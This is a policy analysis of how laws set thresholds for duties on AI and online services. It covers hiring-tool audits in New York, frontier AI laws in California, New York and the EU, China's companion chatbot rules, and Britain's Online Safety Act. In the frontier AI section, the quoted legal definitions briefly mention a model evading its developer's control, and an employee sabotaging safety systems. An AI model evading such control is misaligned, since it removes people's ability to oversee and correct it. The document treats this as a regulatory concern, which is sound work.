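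Employers can lose as well. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when many firms adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each used before.

In an invented example, an excellent engineer applies to five firms. Recruiters at each firm overlook her 30% of the time, independently of one another, so the chance that all five miss her is about 0.2%. The firms then switch to a shared tool that overlooks people like her only 20% of the time. Each firm is now more likely to spot her, but all five get the same result from the tool, so the chance that they all miss her rises to 20%.

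Counting the people each employer screens would not measure this risk, which depends on how much of a person's job market uses the same tool. A vendor's share of the applications in a town or occupation may therefore matter as much as the total number it screens.

### New York City lets employers judge their own coverage

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to choose among candidates must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex. They must also post a summary of the audit online and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no minimum number of employees or applicants.

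The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, an employer meets that test if it relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses the score to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight and three other factors 20% each is covered. If a second employer uses the same tool but gives the score 30% and the interview and work experience 35% each, it is not covered, so someone who applied to both would be protected only at the first.

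Employers make this judgment themselves, so one near the threshold can leave the law's scope by changing a weighting on paper, which is even easier than reporting 49 employees in France.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers had complied. In late 2023, they had 155 students at Cornell University search for audits and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites were searched. The results were:

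| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Even 5% may be too high for employers generally, because Wright and colleagues drew their sample from a list that included employers already known to have posted an audit. But the students could have missed documents, and some employers may send notices only after a person applies.

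The low numbers don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, or may give the score too little weight to be covered. It may also be breaking the law because it doesn't know about it, is using the tool before finding an auditor, or is hiding a bad audit result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell compliance from violation. When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs.

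Publishing an audit can also be risky because it could help someone sue. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. If 50% of men and 40% of women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city fines $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a federal lawsuit could cost far more. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

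### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, posted by 31 organisations, including some vendors. These audits covered only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, and just over half contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

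The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. This solves the problem of small numbers and in effect measures the product across deployers. But an employer can then post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies, that seemed to include results from the same calculations. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer named on the report.

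Both pooled and unpooled audits have other problems. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in some audits it was unknown for most applicants. About 16% of the audit reports relied on test data instead of real applications, and at least one of those used randomly generated scores, which don't show how the tool treats people.

The only official review so far is an audit of the city's enforcement by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises it. The city's consumer and worker protection department had looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations. The department relies on complaints to learn of violations, but when the Comptroller's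 staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, operators sent 75% of them to the wrong place. The department accepted most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

Checking published audits more carefully will not reveal how many of the employers without one are covered by the law. Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer says it carries. They also want a central public collection of audits, as do Gerchick and colleagues. With both changes, a missing audit would be much stronger evidence of a violation.

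### Who should owe the duty

Lawmakers can require each employer, the vendor, or both to check hiring software. Each party lacks information that another holds.

| Party | What it knows | What it usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How the model works, what data trained it, which customers have switched it on | How much weight each employer gives the score, applicants' ages |
| Employer | Its cutoffs and weightings, whom it interviewed and hired | How the model works, how it scores other employers' applicants |
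| Auditor | Whatever the employer or vendor hands over | Anything they withhold |
| Applicant | Their own rejections | Whether software scored them, how others fared |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules do not specify how auditors should get access to the algorithm or what evidence they should collect.

A duty on every employer is expensive for what it achieves. If each test costs a fixed $60,000, the 5,000 employers would spend $300 million, or $300 per applicant, testing the same product 5,000 times, and most would have too few applicants to learn anything from the results. Exempting employers with few applicants would remove the cost, but it would also leave no one with a duty to test. New York put the duty on employers partly because a city has power over employers within it but not over vendors based elsewhere.

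If the vendor owed the duty once its total reach passed a threshold, one test would use a million records and cost 6 cents per applicant. The vendor can count the people its tool scores because it knows which customers have switched it on. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to combine the counts for all of a vendor's products, since a vendor could otherwise stay under the threshold by offering one tool as several. The test would not show how employers use the scores. One employer might interview only people rated "strong" while another rejects only those rated "low", and the same ratings could harm older applicants badly at the first and hardly at all at the second.

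A shared duty would divide the work according to who has the information, much as Colorado's 2024 act split duties between developers and deployers. The vendor could test the tool on pooled records and give every customer the results. Each employer, whatever its size, could record its cutoffs, tell applicants about the tool and report outcomes to the vendor. This would cost a small employer little, and the tool would not be exempt just because every employer using it is small.

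Customers' contracts could prevent a vendor from testing its software. Workday's contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data, except under a court order, so a law would need to authorise the testing explicitly. It would also need to specify who is liable when the vendor's test is sound but an employer's use of the scores is not. Otherwise each could blame the other, as in Lin's hypothetical case. A vendor below the reach threshold is harder to deal with, because its customers would have to rely on a tool that nobody had tested. A simple answer is to require such a vendor to give its customers, or their auditor, enough access to test the tool themselves.

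## Frontier AI laws: revenue, computing power and the size of the developer

A duty to test hiring software could begin once a vendor's product screens a certain number of applicants. American state laws on the most advanced AI models, often called frontier models, also apply to the company that builds the product, but their duties don't depend on how many people it reaches. California and New York base them on the computing power used to train a model and the developer's revenue.

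One reason to ignore reach is that these laws aim to prevent disasters, which a single user of a capable model might cause. Both states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The number of people harmed helps define the risk but does not affect which developers owe the duties.

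### Two tests in California and New York

California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and its duties began on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then signed an amended version in March 2026 that copies most of California's definitions. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

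*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year, so the revenue test matters only for companies that already meet the computing test. DLA Piper (2025) notes that President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, also used 10^26.

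The count of calculations includes later work on the model as well as the original training run. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 calculations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to refine it has used 1.1 × 10^26 in total, which exceeds the threshold.

Affiliates are people or companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. A laboratory that earns $20 million counts as large if a retailer with $10 billion of revenue controls it. If a cloud company owns 30% of the laboratory without controlling it, none of the cloud company's revenue counts toward the laboratory's total, whereas the EU's definition of a small firm would add 30% of the cloud company's figures.

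California's act adds up affiliates' revenue but doesn't expressly add up their computing power. Suppose one subsidiary uses 8 × 10^25 calculations to train a model and a sister company uses 5 × 10^25 to refine it. The model exceeds the computing threshold, but each company might argue that it isn't a frontier developer because it didn't use enough computing power itself. That argument would be harder to make in New York, where the amended act defines a person to include a group acting in concert, according to the New York State Senate's text.

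The table shows which duties come with each test.

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report when releasing a frontier model | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Also a summary of risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' role |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Same |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and none about following its own framework |
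| Not retaliate against safety staff who raise concerns (California only) | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous channel |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks | No | Yes, reviewed yearly |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using its own models internally | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| File a statement of ownership and pay towards the regulator's costs (New York only) | No | Yes |
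| Civil penalties for breaking the disclosure and reporting rules | None in either act | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeats in New York |

Both acts give developers 24 hours to warn the authorities of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Smaller developers have reporting duties too, but the penalty clauses in both states cover only large frontier developers. Staff in California can still sue a smaller developer for retaliation.

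The $500 million threshold probably won't lead many developers to keep their revenue just below it. Suppose the extra duties cost $5 million a year and a developer keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar of revenue. It would need another $25 million of revenue, or 5%, to cover that cost. A company whose revenue doubles every year grows by that much in under a month. A developer close to the threshold could still delay the duties by a year by booking a large contract in January instead of December, because the test uses only the previous calendar year's revenue.

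Before passing the bill, California's lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists both among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Lawmakers also removed the attorney general's power to change the definition of a covered developer. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether a company can tell in advance if it will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

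SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A late amendment added that the computing must have cost at least $100 million, so that falling computing prices wouldn't bring in ever more models. The two thresholds coincide when a dollar buys 10^18 calculations. If the price then halved, a run of 10^26 calculations would cost $50 million and would no longer be covered, and only runs of at least 2 × 10^26 would be.

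New York's original act also had a $100 million cost test and covered models made by distillation, which means training a new model on a frontier model's outputs. The 2026 amendment removed both provisions.

### Regulating the developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer a trigger that doesn't depend on any model. Their sample wording applies the duties to a company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they would let lawmakers choose another.

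Some argue that training computation is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better when it has more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, although its training very probably used no more than 10^26 calculations.

Computing power is also difficult to define. Developers often use one model to write training material for another, and lawmakers would have to decide whether that computation counts. They would also have to decide how to count training runs that fail and restart, and models that keep learning after release. If two states choose differently, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other.

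The larger argument is that some dangers come from what a developer does outside any single model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might combine a highly capable model that lacks knowledge of biological weapons with a weaker one that has it. A rule that applies to each model separately could miss all three. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to financial firms, where one failure in a company's processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

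Regulating the company also avoids having to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. A developer could regularly report any major new capability it had found in its systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reject a trigger based directly on dangerous capabilities, because it would reward developers for not looking for them.

They answer the objection that a developer could divide its research budget among several companies, each spending less than $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already deal with similar evasion by banks and employers, and that an attempt would be obvious because only five to ten American firms work at the frontier. This is convincing for firms of that size. It's harder to tell which spending counts when a large technology company develops AI alongside its other products.

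The other objection is that smaller firms may one day build dangerous models too. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to this. They argue that the most advanced developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. For other developers' models, they suggest protecting critical infrastructure against misuse of AI, and they worry that restricting who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty. California's legislature made a similar choice when it wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and could need another law.

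SB 53 already partly follows this approach. A model's computing power triggers the act, but the framework that a large developer must publish covers cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's use of its own models. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described such a mixture as a possible intermediate step.

### An investor's case for revenue

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups, argues for revenue as the trigger. Its article *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) argues that tests based on cost or computing power will burden small developers that lawmakers mean to spare. Startups may have to spend heavily on training to compete, so a large training bill doesn't show that a company can afford lawyers, whereas a company with high revenue probably can.

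Appenzeller and Perault also argue that nobody can fairly assign the cost of a model when several companies contribute to it. If one developer spends $40 million on a model and gives it away, and another spends $10 million refining it, the second developer's cost could be $10 million or $50 million. They cite a model that DeepSeek made by refining Meta's Llama with material from one of DeepSeek's own models. They estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000, the research behind the material cost millions of dollars, and all the related research at both companies cost close to $1 billion.

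This is a strong objection to counting the cost of a model, but not to counting a company's yearly research budget, which is in its own accounts. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final run, and they argue from this that even a $100 million threshold could catch startups. On that estimate, a developer whose final run costs $50 million may have spent $500 million in all, so its yearly budget is a much better measure of the scale of its work.

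Appenzeller and Perault also propose very high revenue thresholds. They reject the $5 million threshold in a Colorado proposal as far too low, and point to $100 billion in a Texas proposal and a $550 billion cutoff in a congressional bill on online platforms. A $100 billion threshold would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, which would have suited investors in AI startups. The states' $500 million threshold is much stricter, though it still exempts nearly every startup.

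### Four difficult cases

The table applies the tests to four invented companies.

| Company | Trained a model above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Treatment in California and New York | Spends over $1 billion a year on AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that spends $1.5 billion a year and sells nothing | Yes | No | Lighter duties | Yes |
| Bank with $50 billion of revenue that uses other companies' models | No | Yes | Not covered | No |
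| Developer with $3 billion of revenue and a $2 billion research budget, whose models all stay under 10^26 | No | Yes | Not covered | Yes |
| Chatbot company with 12 employees and five million users | No | No | Not covered | No |

The laboratory's case shows the weakness of a revenue threshold. It can afford to comply because its investors have given it billions, but it doesn't have to publish a safety framework. If it never releases its model to outsiders, it doesn't have to publish the basic report either. It must still report incidents. The duty that would suit it best, to assess the risks of using a powerful model internally, applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

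A revenue threshold alone would be too broad because it would also cover the bank. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models aren't frontier developers. The bank's status is a little less certain if it refines a downloaded frontier model with its own data. The definition refers to the computing power that "the person has used", so a small addition by the bank shouldn't count as training the whole model. Cooley still advises companies that refine frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

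DeepSeek is a difficult case for most of these tests. It estimated that the final training run of V3, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million. At $100 million per 10^26 calculations, that would buy about 5.6 × 10^24, roughly a twentieth of the threshold. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so its revenue doesn't reflect how widely people use them. The affiliate rule would add the revenue of High-Flyer, the hedge fund under the same control, but only if DeepSeek first met the computing test. A spending test avoids that problem but requires an American regulator to check the accounts of a private Chinese company.

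### When leading models stay under the line

The developer with $3 billion of revenue is a fairly plausible example. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN's *Shortform* (2026), quotes him as saying that many used considerably less. It also reports a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its results. California also counts that stage, so the figures are comparable.

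The computing test therefore misses some of the models it was meant to cover. A Claude model below the threshold isn't a frontier model, so California's act doesn't require Anthropic to publish a report on the model's risks or apply its framework to the model. Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer because of its largest models. Another commenter, replying to backslashN, points out that Kaplan's wording is consistent with Mythos and Fable, the company's most powerful models, having used more than 10^26 operations in training. This is an outsider's inference, but one such model is enough, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" one.

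A competitor that matched these results without ever training a larger model would have no obligations under SB 53, whatever its revenue. Legislators could lower the computing threshold, but it would then cover more models far behind the frontier. They could instead cover any developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, a combination Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for. Spending is a better alternative trigger than revenue, which would also cover the bank.

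Kaplan's post responds to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories measure their progress by pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower figure indicates a stronger model. He suggested that each company commit to staying within agreed limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

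Unlike a count of calculations, loss would reflect improvements in algorithms. But Kaplan notes that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve scientific problems and write code, and he sees drawbacks to basing a limit on it. A legal threshold would also need an agreed set of test text that developers couldn't train on. Loss is an unlikely trigger for now, although it could help regulators see whether a computing threshold has become outdated.

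### Reach in the EU's rules for models

The EU's AI Act also uses a computing threshold, but it lets the European Commission consider how many people and businesses use a model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American figure. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 calculations would therefore exceed the EU threshold but not California's. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act sets no minimum revenue, so a laboratory with nothing to sell would have these duties once it put such a model on the EU market.

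The Commission can also designate a model that is below 10^25, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computing power used, or an indication such as the cost or energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
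- results on tests of ability, and how autonomously the model can act
- the model's reach among businesses
- the number of registered end users

The Act gives a figure only for reach among businesses. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This is only one item on the list, so the Commission must still decide whether the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A developer gains little by staying just below 10,000 business users, because the Commission could designate its model anyway.

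Ten thousand business users is a low threshold in a union with more than 30 million businesses. It also counts business customers rather than the people they serve, so an app with ten million users counts the same as a shop with three employees. A model that developers give away can spread widely without any registered business users, so the count would miss much of DeepSeek's reach. The Commission could use the number of end users instead, but Annex XIII doesn't set a figure or define a registered end user. Röttger and colleagues propose counting repeat users, which would partly fill that gap.

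Annex XIII is one of the few legal provisions on general-purpose models that use both computing power and reach as criteria. It treats a widely used model as a possible danger even if the model is not especially capable. However, the developer of a popular model trained with fewer than 10^25 calculations can't be sure in advance whether the duties will apply.

### Proposals in Congress

The US Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The draft used the same revenue threshold as the states. According to ArcaMax, it would have required large frontier developers with more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year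 to publish safety frameworks.

In July they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the developer's size, including risk frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. California and New York had both dropped audits, which are expensive. If audits applied only above $500 million of revenue, a developer would have more reason to delay crossing that threshold than it has under the state laws.

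Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares a revised version of the FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, so its central duty depends on the model and its release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and so supervise the companies themselves, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a duty that depends on what a model has done.

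All three federal proposals would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. A developer could therefore face a federal test as well as the California and New York thresholds of 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in revenue.

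## Companion chatbots: user counts in China and small services with serious harms

Companion chatbots play a friend, a lover or a dead relative. Unlike frontier models, they mostly endanger the people who talk to them, so the number of users looks like a natural trigger for obligations. China has set a user threshold as one of several triggers.

In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and four other agencies issued measures on human-like AI services, effective 15 July. The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of talking, and that sustain an emotional interaction. They exclude customer service bots, work assistants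 and study tools unless these also do this.

### An assessment before the first user

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) covers the duties article by article. Providers must tell users that they are talking to a machine, remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and step in when someone seems about to harm themselves, including by contacting a guardian or emergency contact. They may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. These duties apply regardless of the number of users, although the moderation staff and tools only have to suit the size and type of the service.

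A provider must also assess the safety of its service and send a report to the provincial office of the CAC when:

- it launches a service or adds human-like features to an existing one
- new technology changes the service significantly
- the service has 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- a risk to national security or the public interest appears
- the CAC or a provincial office tells it to

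The monthly figure is about one in 14,000 of China's people, a far smaller share than the EU's line of 45 million users.

The report covers the service's safeguards, its training data, and how it recognises and handles users in crisis. It also covers the number and ages of users, how long they use the service, how the provider protects minors and old people and handles complaints, and whether it has fixed serious problems found earlier.

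The provider does the assessment itself. The provincial office reviews the reports on paper once a year, and can order a new assessment or inspect the company if one is missing. The full text, translated in the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), does not require a provider to wait for the office's approval. App stores come closest to an approval step, because they have to check a companion app's assessment and filings and can refuse to list it. A service that runs only on a website doesn't go through this check.

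A four-person firm that releases a companion app must therefore complete an assessment at launch, before the app has any users. If the user count were the only trigger, the firm could run the app for years without one. The launch trigger also leaves firms little reason to stay under the user threshold. A firm that stops at 99,000 monthly users avoids only the second assessment, and a firm that splits its service into several apps has to assess each one, because each is a new launch.

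The user-count trigger is still useful because a provider with 100,000 monthly users has records of their ages and hours of use, which it could only guess before launch. The trigger also covers services that were already running on 15 July. On a literal reading, though, if such a service had 60,000 monthly users and added no new features, the measures would not require an assessment until a risk appeared or the regulator told the provider to act.

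Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that the assessment report has no separate heading for emotional dependence, the harm the rule is mainly about. Dependence may show up only indirectly, for example in the figures on hours of use.

### What happened after 15 July

The largest platforms dropped the product in response. Tencent's Yuanbao ended its user-made characters on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen ended theirs around 15 July. Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million. *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (Fu, 2026) describes a 24-year-old woman who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and lost him without a goodbye. Other users tried to rebuild their companions by loading old chats into different apps.

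The measures don't forbid companions for adults, so the platforms went further than they had to. A computer scientist interviewed for *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), linked the withdrawal to the characters' long-term memory and assigned roles, which can make users feel that they are talking to a real person. Users had created many of these characters, and a platform would have had to keep all of them within the rules. Doubao and Qwen are mainly general assistants, and removing a side feature was probably cheaper than policing it. The fines can't have mattered much, since they are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone has come to harm, but regulators can also order a provider to shut down its service.

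ByteDance sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its app for chatting with AI characters. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on the day the rules took effect, said only that the app "may" verify ages. Smaller apps also kept running. If a million people left the big platforms for 20 apps with 50,000 users each, none of the 20 would reach the user threshold, though any new one would need an assessment at launch.

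Official figures so far provide little information about compliance. 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the CAC, reports that 133 generative AI services completed a required filing in September and October, and that one of them offers human-like interaction. This filing is a separate duty under older rules, and an app built on another company's filed model only has to register with a local office. One such filing in two months could mean that few companies are launching companions, or that most build them on models already filed. The figure doesn't show how many companies have done a safety assessment.

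The definition may matter more than any of the triggers, because a service outside it owes no assessment whatever its size. A writing assistant can become a confidant without anyone having planned it. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, describe a proposal by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing, made while the measures were still a draft. A conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions:

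- The system is actively recognising the user's emotions.
- What it recognises changes its answers.
- It replies in a structured, empathetic style.

Under that test, a general assistant that detects a user's sadness and softens its tone would be covered for that conversation. The final text instead requires the interaction to be "sustained", which is narrower but leaves providers to judge how long an interaction must last to qualify.

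Regulators kept both user thresholds from the December 2025 draft, as the news site 环球网 reproduced it. They softened other provisions, including one that would have required a human to take over the conversation whenever a user clearly raised self-harm.

### California's companion law and its labelling law

California has a rule for companion chatbots too, and another for AI-made content. Only the second has a user threshold.

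| | SB 243 | SB 942 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Any companion chatbot offered to people in California | Generative AI systems open to Californians, with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2026, moved from 1 January by a 2025 amendment |
| Main duties | Disclose that it is AI where a reasonable person could be misled, follow a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and give known minors a break reminder every three hours | Put hidden marks in AI-made images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool |
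| Enforcement | Injured users can sue | The attorney general and city or county lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately |

SB 243 also requires safeguards to protect minors from sexually explicit material. Operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027.

The law spares small firms some of the cost even without a size threshold, because much of its enforcement comes through lawsuits, and a firm that injures nobody has little to pay. An injured person can claim the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. But a family can sue over a suicide only after it has happened, and a small firm may, as Kaplow warned, have no money to pay damages. China's launch assessment avoids both problems but relies on providers to assess themselves honestly. Singer and Sheehan note that neither system has been tested at scale.

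The threshold in SB 942 makes sense for a detection tool, which costs about as much to build for a thousand users as for ten million. It works less well for the marks, because someone who wants to pass off a fake video as real can choose a generator with 200,000 users or run a downloaded model at home, and the video doesn't have to carry a mark. The statute also defines the count loosely. It requires the system to be accessible in California but doesn't specify that the million people must be there, or how many months to average over. A chatbot that produces only text, like the invented recipe service with five million users, would have nothing to mark.

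### A local representative in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, includes an obligation that either firm size or reach can trigger. A foreign AI company with no office in the country must name a local representative if it meets any one of several tests. The tests include total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year, revenue of 10 billion won (about $7 million) from AI services, and an average of 1 million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of that year.

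The user test covers popular free services that earn almost nothing, which both revenue tests would miss. The total revenue test can cover a rich company whose AI product hardly anyone in Korea uses. That error does little harm, because appointing a representative costs a large company little and mainly gives the authorities someone to contact. Applying the rule to any company that meets just one of the tests would be much harder to defend if the rule required a yearly audit.

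A daily count is also stricter than a monthly one. If each user opens a service on six days a month, a million daily users means about five million monthly users.

### Britain and the small, risky forum

A trigger based on reach misses small services that do grave harm to a few people. Britain debated this problem under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires every service on which people can post to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and to protect children if they are likely to use it. Services in the top group, Category 1, must also give adults tools to avoid some legal but harmful posts, including posts that encourage suicide, and must enforce their own terms consistently.

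Campaigners, including the suicide prevention charity Samaritans and the Molly Rose Foundation, wanted Category 1 to include small but dangerous sites. Their main example was a suicide forum that journalists had linked to at least 50 deaths in Britain. Such a forum has few members, but many of them are already in danger, and much of what they post is legal. The government's bill had based Category 1 on both user numbers and features. In July 2023 the House of Lords voted to let ministers use features without a minimum number of users, and the government accepted the change.

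Ministers then chose not to use that power. In March 2024 Ofcom, the regulator, advised that Category 1 should cover services with more than 34 million British users and a system that recommends content, as well as services with more than 7 million users, such a system, and a way to reshare posts. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, accepted the advice that December, and the regulations took effect in February 2025.

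The Act told ministers to consider how easily, quickly and widely content spreads on a service, which tends to single out large services. The government also argued that the basic duties already apply to small forums, and Ofcom set up a team to pursue the dangerous ones. Ofcom oversees more than 100,000 services, so a threshold helps it decide where to focus.

A small companion app illustrates the campaigners' case. Suppose an assessment costs $60,000 plus $10 per user and would prevent one death per 3,000 users. If society values a prevented death at $10 million, the benefit is about $3,300 per user, and Bradford's formula makes the assessment worthwhile from about 18 users. But a regulator can't apply this in advance without knowing which small services are deadly, and most aren't.

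Category 1 status would also probably have done little to reduce the forum's harm. Its members go there to read about suicide, so they would be unlikely to turn on a filter, and a duty to enforce the forum's own terms achieves little if those terms allow the posts. The campaigners were still right that the basic duties leave a gap for content that adults can legally share with each other.

In April 2025 Ofcom opened an investigation into a suicide forum under the basic duties, which have no user threshold. It was Ofcom's first investigation into a single service under the Act. The forum later blocked visitors from Britain, though people can get around such a block with a tool that hides their location.

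User-count thresholds can also cover large services that pose little risk. Wikipedia has enough British readers that it could fall into Category 1, and the Wikimedia Foundation challenged the regulations because some of the duties could force volunteer editors to verify their identities. The High Court dismissed the case in August 2025, but the judge warned that the ruling did not permit Ofcom and the government to seriously disrupt Wikipedia.

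### Victims who never used the service

A count of users would include the forum's members and people with AI companions, but it can miss people harmed by someone else's use of a service. In 2023, schoolchildren in Almendralejo, a town in south-west Spain, used an AI app to turn photographs of girls they knew into fake nudes, which they shared. More than 20 girls came forward, some as young as 11, and in 2024 a youth court sentenced 15 minors to a year's probation.

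The girls had not opened the app, agreed to its terms or sent it anything, so the usual count of users would have left out every victim. If the 15 had been its only users, the app would have fallen far below every user threshold in China, California, South Korea and Britain.

Other parts of these laws would hardly have helped. The Chinese measures require providers to take complaints from the public as well as from users, but they don't cover picture generators, which offer no emotional interaction. A hidden mark of the kind SB 942 requires could help prove that a picture is fake, but it wouldn't undo the humiliation, which doesn't depend on classmates believing the picture is real.

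An operator could count uploaded photographs, which would be closer to the number of victims than a count of accounts. But the total would include pictures that people took of themselves, and the operator usually can't tell whether the person in a photograph consented. A threshold of 1,000 uploads would also have excluded all the pictures in Almendralejo if the app had been new and the children its first users.

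## Should duties follow the organisation or the number of people reached?

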